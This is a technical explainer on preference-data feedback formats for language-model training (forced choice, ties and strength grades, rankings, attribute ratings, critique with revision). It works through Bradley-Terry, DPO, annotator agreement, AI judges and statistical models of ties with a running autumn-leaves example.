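# Choosing a feedback format for preference data: forced pairs, ties and strength grades, rankings, attribute ratings, and critique with revision

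## The five formats and how their labels train a model

Preference data are recorded judgements about a language model's outputs, such as which of two answers is better, how good an answer is, or what is wrong with it. Developers collect them because most readers can tell a better answer from a worse one, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. After its first training, on large amounts of text, a language model just continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model whose further training included preference data, answers in two sentences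 and stops.

Before collecting preference data, a developer must decide what to ask the annotator, the person who gives the feedback. In a forced choice, the annotator picks the better of two responses. A looser version also allows a tie or includes a strength grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The annotator may instead rank several responses, score each response on separate qualities such as correctness and clarity, or critique a response and revise it. All five formats feed the same kind of training, but they require different work from the annotator and produce different records.

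### From a prompt to a reward

The developer takes a prompt, such as a user's question, and has a language model write two or more responses to it. Generation is partly random, so one model can produce several different responses to the same prompt. Developers generally sample from a recent version of the model they are training, or from a close relative, because, as Lambert explains, models differ in their writing habits and judgements about a close relative's text are more useful in training. The annotator reads the responses and gives a judgement, which the developer stores in a dataset with the prompt and the responses. A preferred response may still be incorrect, because the annotator only compares it with the other responses shown.

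In the older of two common training routes, the developer next trains a reward model. This is a language model with a new output layer, which produces a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response taken together. An annotator who compares two responses never supplies that number, so training needs an assumption that links rewards to choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the chance that an annotator prefers response i to response j as

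P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The predicted choices depend only on differences between rewards. Adding ten points to every reward changes none of them, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own.

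As a running example, take a prompt that asks why leaves change colour in autumn, and four responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0. Response D blames frost, which is wrong. The other three are correct and differ in how well they explain the matter. (In practice nobody knows the true rewards. The example simply stipulates them, so that one can see how much of them a given format recovers.) The Bradley-Terry model then gives these chances:

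| Comparison | Reward difference | Chance that the annotator prefers the first |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| B against C | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| A against D | 2.0 | 0.88 |

Even an annotator who behaves exactly as the model assumes will pick D as the better response about one time in eight, and will choose between B and C with nearly even odds.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible. For each record it reduces the loss

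loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model already gives the four responses their true rewards, with A's reward 2.0 above D's. The loss is then 0.13 on a record where the annotator chose A over D and 2.13 on a record where the annotator chose D. Each record pushes the chosen response's reward up relative to the other's, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. That force is 0.12 when the annotator chose A and 0.88 when the annotator chose D. If annotators choose A in 88 of 100 comparisons, the pushes in the two directions cancel when the difference reaches 2.0. The size of the learned reward difference therefore depends on how often annotators choose the response with the lower reward.

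The language model writes responses to new prompts, the trained reward model scores them in place of the annotator, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward is only a proxy for quality and hard optimisation can produce text that scores well without being good. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

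### Training on pairs directly

The second route does without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it under that name, usually shortened to DPO. The derivation starts from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. That problem has an exact solution: the best model gives each response its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where β sets the weight of the penalty. Solving this equation for the reward gives

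r = β · log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Two responses to one prompt share the last term, so it cancels out of their reward difference. That difference can go directly into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the language model can be trained on this loss with ordinary gradient methods. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A about 7.4 times as probable as before (a log ratio of 2) and B about a twentieth as probable (a log ratio of −3). The log ratios differ by 5, so the implied reward difference is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the implied chance that an annotator prefers A is again 0.62.

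DPO therefore still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Basic DPO also needs a chosen and a rejected response in every record, so a developer who has collected any other kind of feedback must first convert it into pairs.

### One example in five formats

The table shows the feedback an annotator might give on the four responses if the annotator's judgments happen to agree with the true rewards.

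| Format | Question | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which of these two is better? | A over B; B over C; A over D |
| Tie or strength grade | Which is better and by how much, or is neither better? | A slightly better than B; B and C tie; A much better than D |
| Ranking | What is the order from best to worst? | A, B, C, D |
| Attribute ratings | How good is each response from 1 to 5, first for correctness, then for clarity? | A: 5 and 5; B: 5 and 4; C: 5 and 4; D: 1 and 4 |
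| Critique with revision | What is wrong with this response, and how should it read? | On D: "Frost is not the cause; the green pigment breaks down", with a rewritten version of D |

Only the first record, the forced pair, fits the loss unchanged. With ties and grades, the developer must change the loss or discard the extra information, and Lambert reports that the most common practice is to keep only the direction of the preference. A developer can split a ranking of four responses into six pairs, or use it whole with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to orderings. Ratings can train a reward model by regression, or supply pairs of a higher-rated and a lower-rated response. The critique contains no number, but the rewritten D and the original D make a pair.

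### Relative and absolute, ordinal and cardinal

Feedback is relative when it relates two or more responses to each other, and absolute when it concerns only one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. Absolute feedback assigns a value to a single target, and relative feedback assigns a relation (better, worse or equal) to several. Feedback counts as relative only if the contrast is explicit and made in a shared context, so a score for response D is absolute even though an annotator who has just read response A may well be silently comparing the two.

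By this definition, forced choices, ties, strength grades and rankings are all relative, and attribute ratings are absolute. Critique with revision is partly each. The critique is absolute because it concerns one response, while Metz and colleagues class corrections as relative because a correction compares a new version with the old one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats corrections as the relative counterpart of demonstrations (examples of good behaviour), just as comparisons are the relative counterpart of ratings. Jiang, Chen and colleagues likewise class edited responses as pairwise comparisons in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024).

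Ratings of one response and comparisons of two can look alike in an interface, because both can be whole numbers from 1 to 5. In Lambert's examples, a 4 means "good" on a scale for one response, but on a scale for two it means the second response is better.

Labels also differ in how much they convey about the size of a difference. Ordinal information gives only an order, while cardinal information gives distances that one can add and compare, so that an improvement of 5 is worth five improvements of 1. The ranking A, B, C, D is ordinal, so it doesn't show that C trails B by 0.1 and D trails C by 1.4. Strength grades convey more, but "much better" is still only a higher step than "slightly better", at no stated distance. Scores from 1 to 5 look cardinal but may not be, because an annotator's step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5.

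Bradley-Terry training produces cardinal rewards from ordinal choices by using the frequencies described above. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) objects that frequency is the wrong measure of importance. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice. Because the choice frequencies are similar, the model assigns the two improvements similar differences in reward. The paper adds that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the frequency can't be observed. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar comparisons across prompts, but pooling doesn't help with the spelling example because it only improves the estimate of how reliably people choose, not how much the choice matters.

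### Measuring agreement

Annotators disagree with one another, and researchers often judge a format by how much. Raw agreement misleads, because two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two annotators each pick the left-hand response half the time and agree on 80 of 100 pairs, chance alone would produce 50 agreements, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If each picks the left-hand response 90% of the time, chance would produce 82, and the same 80 agreements give κ = −0.11.

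Kappa depends heavily on which pairs the developer put into the dataset, so a low value does not by itself show that annotators were careless. Two annotators who both follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge A against D independently agree with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 0.79. If the left-right order on the screen is random, their kappa is 0.58. On B against C, the same two annotators agree half the time, so their kappa is about zero. Comparing two formats by kappa therefore makes sense only if annotators saw similar responses in both.

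### What the labels are for

Different formats suit different uses. A reward model has to score all kinds of responses on one scale, and a developer can train it on pairs, rankings or scores. DPO trains on pairs, preferably of text close to what the model itself writes.

Comparisons do not identify what is wrong with a response. The label "A over D" does not show that the mistake was blaming frost. A correctness score of 1 narrows the problem to correctness, and a critique can name the mistake. Comparisons also cover only the responses the model has already produced. If the model had blamed frost in all four, the best of them would still be wrong, and only a revision would add a correct response to the dataset. Developers can then train the model to reproduce that revision, without using a comparison.

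When comparing finished models, a developer wants a fair tally of wins and need not train on the votes. The best-known example is Arena, a public website where users see responses from two models and vote. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a set of lecture slides by Lambert, shows an early version of Arena's interface with a button for a tie. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 votes from Arena's web development section, where users prompt two anonymous models and vote for the website they prefer. The researchers removed all ties from that dataset, along with votes from users who had spent less than a minute or more than ten minutes on the sites. A tie can therefore count on a leaderboard even if it is left out of a dataset drawn from the same votes.

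### AI judges as annotators

A language model that answers any of these questions in a person's place is called an AI judge. AI judges are now a common source of labels in openly documented work. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a pool of models writes several responses to each prompt, a judge scores or ranks them, and the developer picks a chosen and a rejected response. It lists Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 among the open models trained on such data. The paper also reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 labeled pairs without a person or an AI judge, by pairing a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and treating the large model's response as better.

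Much less is public about the largest companies. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, and that the industry still often regards human data as a major advantage. NVIDIA, which publishes more than most, has mixed human and AI labels for some of its Nemotron models. AI judges are attractive because they cost far less. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI label at under a cent.

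Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) lists biases that researchers have found in AI judges, including a preference for long answers, sensitivity to the order of presentation and a preference for text from the judge's own model family. For long answers with citations, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges' preferences differ substantially from people's, in ways that vary by dataset. The results of an experiment that compares formats using AI judges may therefore not apply to human annotators.

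Low noise can also cause a problem for the Bradley-Terry model, which infers the size of a difference from how often the judge picks the response it usually rejects. Lambert notes that people commonly set the judge's sampling randomness to zero. If such a judge prefers B to C, it will tend to do so on every repetition, so its record of B against C will look just like its record of A against D.

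## Asking for a choice between two responses

For each forced choice, software should randomize which response goes on the left, so that an annotator's habit of favouring one side doesn't keep helping the same model. Written criteria define "better" and explain how to choose when two qualities conflict, such as when one answer is correct but clumsy and the other reads well but contains a mistake. Lambert describes the instructions that developers agree on with their data suppliers as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities.

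Some pairs should not produce a vote, since both responses may be garbled or the annotator may not know the subject. The interface therefore needs a button that removes the pair and records the reason. An annotator who finds two usable responses about equally good should not use this button and still has to choose one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the design of the Arena site, which has a tie button and a separate button for "both are bad". Users who can't decide can also keep chatting with the two models until they find a winner.

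A 2019 project on language models had people choose from four responses, and later projects moved to two (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*).

### Why comparison avoids private scales

Some annotators are lenient and some are harsh. Suppose a lenient annotator adds a constant b to the reward of every response. When that annotator compares A with B, the constant disappears:

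(r_A + b) − (r_B + b) = r_A − r_B.

An annotator's harshness or leniency shifts scores but doesn't change which of two responses they choose. For example, a harsh annotator who takes 1 off everything gives response A 1.0 instead of 2.0, and a lenient one who adds 1 gives response B 2.5 instead of 1.5. B looks better in the pooled scores, although both annotators would choose A over B. Arena's designers chose pairs because they could not expect a large crowd of users to apply one grading rubric consistently.

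Annotators can use the same rating scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, one annotator's scores averaged 2.30 and another's averaged 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Comparing pairs brought the annotators somewhat closer together. Their rankings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

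Asking for a choice between two responses cancels an annotator's bias only if the bias shifts their judgment of both responses by the same amount. An annotator who gives extra credit for length adds more to the longer response, so that bias still affects the choice.

### What one vote leaves out

A vote for A over B does not record how much better A is, whether both responses are bad, or why the annotator chose A. The annotator may have chosen it for accuracy, clarity or length, and the reward model has to learn which of these mattered from many other pairs.

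A single vote is also weak evidence about direction. If the true chance of a vote for the first response is p, its share among n independent votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the lead to reach the usual 95% threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the developer needs

n ≈ 1.96² · p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)².

The expected lead reaches the threshold at about 60 votes for A against B, where p is 0.62, and about 1,500 for B against C, where p is 0.525. B against C needs roughly 25 times as many votes because the reward difference is a fifth as large and the number of votes grows with the inverse square of that difference. Even with 60 votes on A against B, the observed lead will miss the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the developer needs about 130 votes on A against B and about 3,100 on B against C.

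Developers don't need to collect 3,100 votes on two explanations of autumn leaves, because they can pool similar comparisons across prompts. But pairs of nearly equal responses are still hard to learn from. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained small networks on artificial comparisons whose true scores they knew. When they kept the order of the responses but spaced the scores evenly, so that no two were nearly equal, the networks learned the order more accurately. The gain was largest when there were few comparisons, and it came mostly from the pairs that had been closest.

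### Reading size from disagreement

Bradley-Terry training infers the size of a difference between two responses only from how often people disagree, so it turns any 60:40 split into a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whatever caused the split.

When people want different things from a prompt, a majority vote can favor the response that is worse on average. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from getting response A instead of response B, and 40% lose 3. If everyone votes for the response that suits them, A wins 60:40 and receives the higher reward, even though its average effect relative to B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

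This result depends on people voting reliably. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with those gains and losses as reward differences, the people who gain 1 choose A 73% of the time and the people who lose 3 choose it only 5% of the time. A then gets 46% of the votes and loses. People with more at stake make fewer mistakes, so the mistakes contain some information about the stakes. If every gain and loss were five times as large, hardly anyone would make a mistake, and A would again get almost 60% of the votes.

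In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much benefit can be lost in the worst case when each person follows Bradley-Terry with rewards of their own. They define distortion as the highest average benefit that any model could achieve, divided by the average benefit of the model that training produces. Benefits lie between 0 and 1, and a number k (β in their notation) sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. If each person casts one vote, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. With k at 5, the exact bound is about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method delivers only about 40% of the achievable benefit. RLHF and DPO can do much worse. When the model must also stay close to its starting point, their worst-case distortion grows at least exponentially with k. The worst-case distortion of Nash learning from human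 feedback, which looks for a model that no permitted rival beats in a head-to-head vote, stays near k/2. These results are worst cases over hypothetical populations, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much benefit is lost with any actual dataset.

The same thing can happen with a single evaluator. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives a hypothetical example with two types of action. The evaluator always values the first at 1, but values the second at 10 on 40% of occasions and at 0 on the rest. The first type wins 60% of comparisons, even though the second has an average value of 4.

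### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

Bradley-Terry requires odds to multiply. In the autumn-leaves example, the odds of choosing A over B are 1.65 to 1 and the odds of choosing B over C are 1.11 to 1, so the odds of choosing A over C must be 1.82 to 1. Real votes may not follow this rule. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when they don't, training finds the rewards whose predicted vote shares are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset.

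Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Each prediction is wrong by ten percentage points, and collecting more votes won't change that. If the dataset rarely compares C with A, a model fitted to the same population's votes ranks A highest, so the developer's choice of pairs determines the winner.

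Pukdee and colleagues checked the result with two sets of artificial votes. The first set followed the Bradley-Terry model and the second violated it, but both had the same closest Bradley-Terry fit. After about 131,000 comparisons, the rewards learned from each set were close to that fit. The predicted vote shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first set and 6.6 in the second.

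### Whether choices are enough

Whitfill and Slocum argue that alignment needs cardinal feedback because no training method that uses only choices can be relied on to find the best model. Their proof takes two models that differ on two prompts. For example, one model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the other gives the better-written answer to a casual one. Suppose two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method that uses only choices must give them both the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

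Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. In one experiment, annotators gave both choices and prices on three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the model the annotator preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. The advantage was smaller and more mixed in an ordinary training run. On held-out pairs, the model trained on prices produced the preferred response about as often as the model trained on choices (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better when the researchers weighted pairs by price (56.7% against 52.8%) and worse on pairs that differed only in style (55.6% against 66.7%). Annotators did not have to pay the prices they gave.

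A second impossibility result, from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025), holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. It concerns a model that cannot tell all its prompts apart and so must treat many of them the same way. For example, double-checking might make nine answers in ten slightly worse to read, lowering the value of each by 0.1, and prevent a serious error in the tenth, raising its value by 5. Double-checking would then lose nine comparisons out of ten, even though it raises the average value per answer by 0.41. Zhao and colleagues argue that preference training discourages backtracking in a model's reasoning for this kind of reason.

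Other researchers accept that a choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, but doubt that annotators should rate that strength themselves. Casper and colleagues object that people's numerical scores are often poorly calibrated, take more mental effort than comparisons and vary more between annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps the choice and infers the strength of a preference from how long the annotator took. On simulated data, it recovered the distances between responses better than plain Bradley-Terry training did. *GOPO* (2026) instead trains the language model on the rank order of the rewards and ignores their sizes. This avoids relying on distances that no annotator reported, but it doesn't help the two developers who disagree about the medical question.

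Whitfill and Slocum's proof is simple and hard to fault, but it shows only that choices between responses cannot guarantee finding the most preferred model. A developer who collects only choices loses little if improvements on different prompts rarely compete, or if they matter about equally. Developers have the most reason to ask how much better the chosen response is when one dataset mixes dangerous errors with matters of taste.

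### Should the annotator have to choose?

The main argument for forcing a choice is that annotators who may answer "no difference" can do so to save effort, while those who have to choose must reread the responses and look for a small difference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an NVIDIA dataset whose annotators had to choose, supports this by citing McCarty and Shrum (2000), who found that forced rankings produced more differentiated answers than ratings did. That study didn't compare forced choices with choices that allow ties, so its support is indirect.

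In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some annotators never called a tie and others did so on up to 25.7% of pairs. Those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, and the paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. The spread also shows that annotators have their own thresholds for calling a tie, so allowing ties brings back some of the inconsistency that comparison was supposed to remove.

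The argument against forcing a choice is that it records random choices as preferences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that annotators who see a tie but must choose will pick either response with equal probability. Suppose 45 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, 15 prefer the second and 40 see no difference. If those 40 have to choose, they split evenly and the vote is 65 to 35, which gives a reward difference of 0.62 under Bradley-Terry. Counting only the 60 who had a preference would give 1.10. Most datasets have a single vote per pair, so there are no other votes on the same pair to offset a random choice. Training treats it as a real preference and rewards whatever happened to distinguish the "chosen" response.

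Forced votes also don't show why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that three situations can produce the same 50:50 split. Every annotator may be wavering, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference. Anonymous forced votes cannot distinguish these cases, however many a developer collects. The distinction matters because the developer might want to collect more votes in the first case, train separate models for the two camps in the second, and discard the pair in the third.

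### Signs of trouble

Position bias is the easiest fault to detect. If software randomises the order, each side should win about half the votes, and in 1,000 votes without bias the left-hand share will rarely fall outside 47% to 53%. Suppose A would win 62% of votes against B if the annotator read every pair, but the annotator picks the left-hand response without reading on one pair in five. A's share rises to 70% if it is always on the left, and drops to just under 50%, so that B wins, if it is always on the right. With random order, A still wins with 60%, but establishing this takes about 100 votes instead of about 60.

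Cycles are harder to interpret. An annotator who picks A over B, B over C and C over A may have judged one pair on clarity and another on completeness, which suggests that the criteria are too vague. Cycles also occur by chance when responses are close in quality. An annotator who follows Bradley-Terry exactly will produce a cycle on A, B and C 23% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who chooses at random. The rate falls to 12% on A, B and D, which are further apart. The majority vote can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Developers who collect only one pair per prompt will never see a cycle, because a cycle involves at least three pairs.

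The third check is to show an annotator the same pair again later, with the sides swapped. As with agreement between two annotators, low agreement on a close pair means little, because even an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly would give the same answer twice on A against B only 53% of the time. The developer should therefore repeat pairs with an obvious difference, such as A and D.

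Repeating contested pairs also helps a developer measure lasting differences between people. Saravanan and colleagues show that this can be done by taking the rate at which two annotators disagree and subtracting the rate at which one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. If annotators split into two equal camps and never change their answers, the rates are 50% and zero, so the difference is 50 percentage points. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50% and the difference is zero. Casper and colleagues note that three influential projects from 2020 to 2022 reported agreement of 63% to 77% among annotators or between annotators and researchers, but without repeats such figures don't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness. The method assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent, so an annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it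 may appear more certain than they are. An AI judge without sampling randomness tends to repeat its answer, so the informative test is to swap the positions of the two responses.

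## Letting annotators call a tie

A tie button lets an annotator who sees no difference between two responses say so instead of guessing. Annotators press it for several reasons, so the developer has to find out why they chose a tie before deciding how to use ties in training.

### What a tie can mean

An annotator may call a tie because the two responses are equally good or equally bad, or because each is better in a different way, for example if A explains the leaf pigments more fully and B is easier to read. The annotator may also be unable to tell which is better, or may be tired and want the next pair. A tie called for either of these last two reasons is no evidence that the responses are equal. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, warns of a similar mistake in statistics. Researchers sometimes call two algorithms equivalent because a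 test found no significant difference, when the test may have had too little data. Similarly, an annotator who knows no botany may call a tie between A and D.

Separate buttons keep these cases apart:

| What the annotator means | Button | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| No difference that matters, both usable | Equally good | Train on the pair as a tie |
| Neither is usable | Both bad | Ask for a revision or generate new responses |
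| Each wins on something | Better in different ways | Ask which qualities differ, or clarify the criteria |
| The annotator lacks the knowledge | Cannot tell | Send the pair to an expert |
| The annotator wants to stop | Skip | Show the pair to someone else |

Few annotators will admit to being tired, but they have less reason to mark a tie when they want to skip if skipping doesn't reduce their pay. "Equally good" and "both bad" give a reward model the same information, because Bradley-Terry and the tie models below use only the difference between two rewards. A separate "both bad" button still helps by showing the developer which prompts need better responses.

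The hardest tie to record with a button is "better in different ways." In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) ask an AI judge to name the features on which two items differ and say which item is stronger on each. For A and B, the judge might say that A is more complete and B is more readable. If the judge doesn't mention a feature, their statistical model takes that as a sign that the items are close on it, after allowing for how readily the judge mentions that feature in general. They tested the method on cover letters and online debates, so we can only guess how useful it would be for sorting annotators' ties.

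AI judges can also produce ties because their scale is too coarse. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had AI judges score responses one at a time from 1 to 10, and the judges often gave several responses to a prompt the same score.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

The simplest way to handle ties is to leave them out of the training data. Meta did something close to this for Llama 3 in 2024. It discarded pairs of similar responses and trained with DPO only on pairs whose preferred response was better or significantly better.

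A developer can instead count a tie as half a win for each response. OpenAI's WebGPT project (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, did this when training its reward model. If d is the reward difference between the two responses, the loss on a tie becomes

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

This loss is smallest when d is zero, so each tie pulls the two rewards together. On average, this has the same effect as asking the annotator to flip a coin, but without the randomness.

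*RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with splitting them for models that learn to predict what happens in mazes and puzzles. In the puzzle game Sokoban, splitting ties reduced the prediction error of a baseline method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. The uncertainty intervals overlapped in both cases, and the other two environments showed no consistent pattern. A program declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error. Human ties are less exact, so the result may not carry over to them.

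### Modelling ties

The third option is to give ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two extensions of Bradley-Terry that do this.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people can't perceive very small differences. In their model, the annotator perceives the true difference d plus some random noise, and calls a tie if the result lies within a threshold α of zero. This gives

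P(i wins) = σ(d − α)

P(j wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(i wins) − P(j wins).

With a threshold of zero, ties disappear and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson (1970) started from the odds instead. He required the odds of i winning against j winning to stay exactly as in Bradley-Terry, whatever the number of ties, and he made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning chances. The three outcomes then have probabilities in the proportions

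i wins : j wins : tie = e^r(i) : e^r(j) : δ · e^((r(i) + r(j))/2),

where δ controls how common ties are. Two equal responses tie with probability δ/(2 + δ).

The next table applies both models to the autumn-leaves example. With a Rao-Kupper threshold of 0.5 and a δ of 0.65, equal responses tie 24% of the time in both models.

| Comparison | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
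|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.50, 0.23, 0.27 | 0.47, 0.24, 0.29 |
| B against C | 0.40, 0.24, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.24, 0.36 |
| A against D | 0.82, 0.11, 0.08 | 0.73, 0.17, 0.10 |

The models make nearly the same predictions for close pairs. They differ on A against D, where Davidson's model predicts more ties because its tie probability falls more slowly as the reward difference grows.

This affects training when an annotator calls a surprising tie. Suppose the reward model scores A 2.0 above D and the annotator calls them equal. Splitting the tie pulls the two rewards together with a force of 0.38, on the same scale as the forces given earlier for forced choices. The force is 0.31 under Davidson's model and 0.74 under Rao-Kupper, so careless ties do more harm under Rao-Kupper.

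### What dropping and splitting do to the rewards

Whether dropping ties distorts the rewards depends on how annotators decide to call them. In Davidson's model it doesn't, because the chance of a win among the comparisons that don't end in a tie is exactly the Bradley-Terry chance. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists this as a known property of the model. In the Rao-Kupper model, the remaining votes are those where the annotator perceived a difference above the threshold, so they are more lopsided than the rewards imply.

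Here are the differences that ordinary Bradley-Terry training would learn from a very large number of votes on each pair:

| Comparison | True difference | Rao-Kupper annotators, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper annotators, ties split | Davidson annotators, ties dropped | Davidson annotators, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| B against C | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
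| A against D | 2.0 | 2.38 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.48 |

Splitting ties shrinks the differences under both models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* proves a matching result for forced choices in which Rao-Kupper annotators settle their ties at random. The learned difference is always too small, by at most 0.12 at a threshold of 0.5 and at most 0.96 at a threshold of 1.6.

These distortions seem fairly mild, because within each column they stretch or shrink all the differences by roughly the same factor, which preserves the order of the responses. Firth and colleagues list a related property of Davidson's model. If all pairs of items are compared equally often, the fitted order is the same as in a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. The distortion matters more when annotators call ties more freely on some kinds of prompt than on others. If these annotators follow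 the Rao-Kupper model and the developer drops the ties, the reward model exaggerates differences most on the prompts with the most ties.

A developer can check which model fits better by comparing annotators who often call ties with annotators who rarely do, on the same pairs. Under Davidson's model, both groups should split their non-tie votes in the same proportions, whereas under Rao and Kupper's, the non-tie votes should be more one-sided in the group that often calls ties.

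Dropping ties causes a more serious problem when each pair has only one label, as in most datasets. Under Rao-Kupper with a threshold of 0.5, annotators choose a winner on 76% of pairs as close as B and C, and on 89% of pairs as far apart as A and D. A developer who doesn't already know which response is better therefore learns little about how close a pair is from the fact that an annotator chose a winner. A tie is better evidence, since it is 2.3 times as likely on the close pair. Without ties, the dataset loses the only label that directly pulls near-equal rewards together, and a flexible reward model may push them far apart because of a single vote.

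*Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video on human choices that include ties. It reports that standard Bradley-Terry training often gave tied pairs sizeable reward differences. The paper instead uses the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 1.6, at which two videos with equal rewards would tie two-thirds of the time. It reports that the reward differences for tied pairs then cluster near zero, while those for clear wins stay large.

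### Experiments on training with ties

Chen and colleagues tested how near-equal pairs affect DPO. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of online posts, they trained a model with DPO on all the pairs and then, for each prompt, marked the pair with the smallest reward difference as tied.

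Adding the tied pairs as forced preferences, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, worsened results on all three test sets (two for translation and one for summaries). Adding the same pairs as ties, using either Rao-Kupper or Davidson, kept quality about level with training on clear pairs alone. It didn't raise peak quality, but the models stayed closer to their starting point.

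The reward differences that DPO implies changed more. On new translation pairs, the model trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average difference of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly preferred one translation in many pairs that were tied by construction. Training with Rao-Kupper reduced the average to 0.0 and the standard deviation to 1.3. With the same decision rule, the Rao-Kupper model correctly identified 72% of tied pairs, compared with 33% for the model trained only on clear pairs, but its accuracy on clear pairs was lower, at 75% compared with 87%.

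None of these ties came from annotators. Two translations with nearly equal BLEURT scores might still differ in ways a reader would notice, and the summary ties depended on an earlier model's own rewards. The experiments show that treating near-equal pairs as firm preferences can hurt, but the right way to treat human ties remains an open question.

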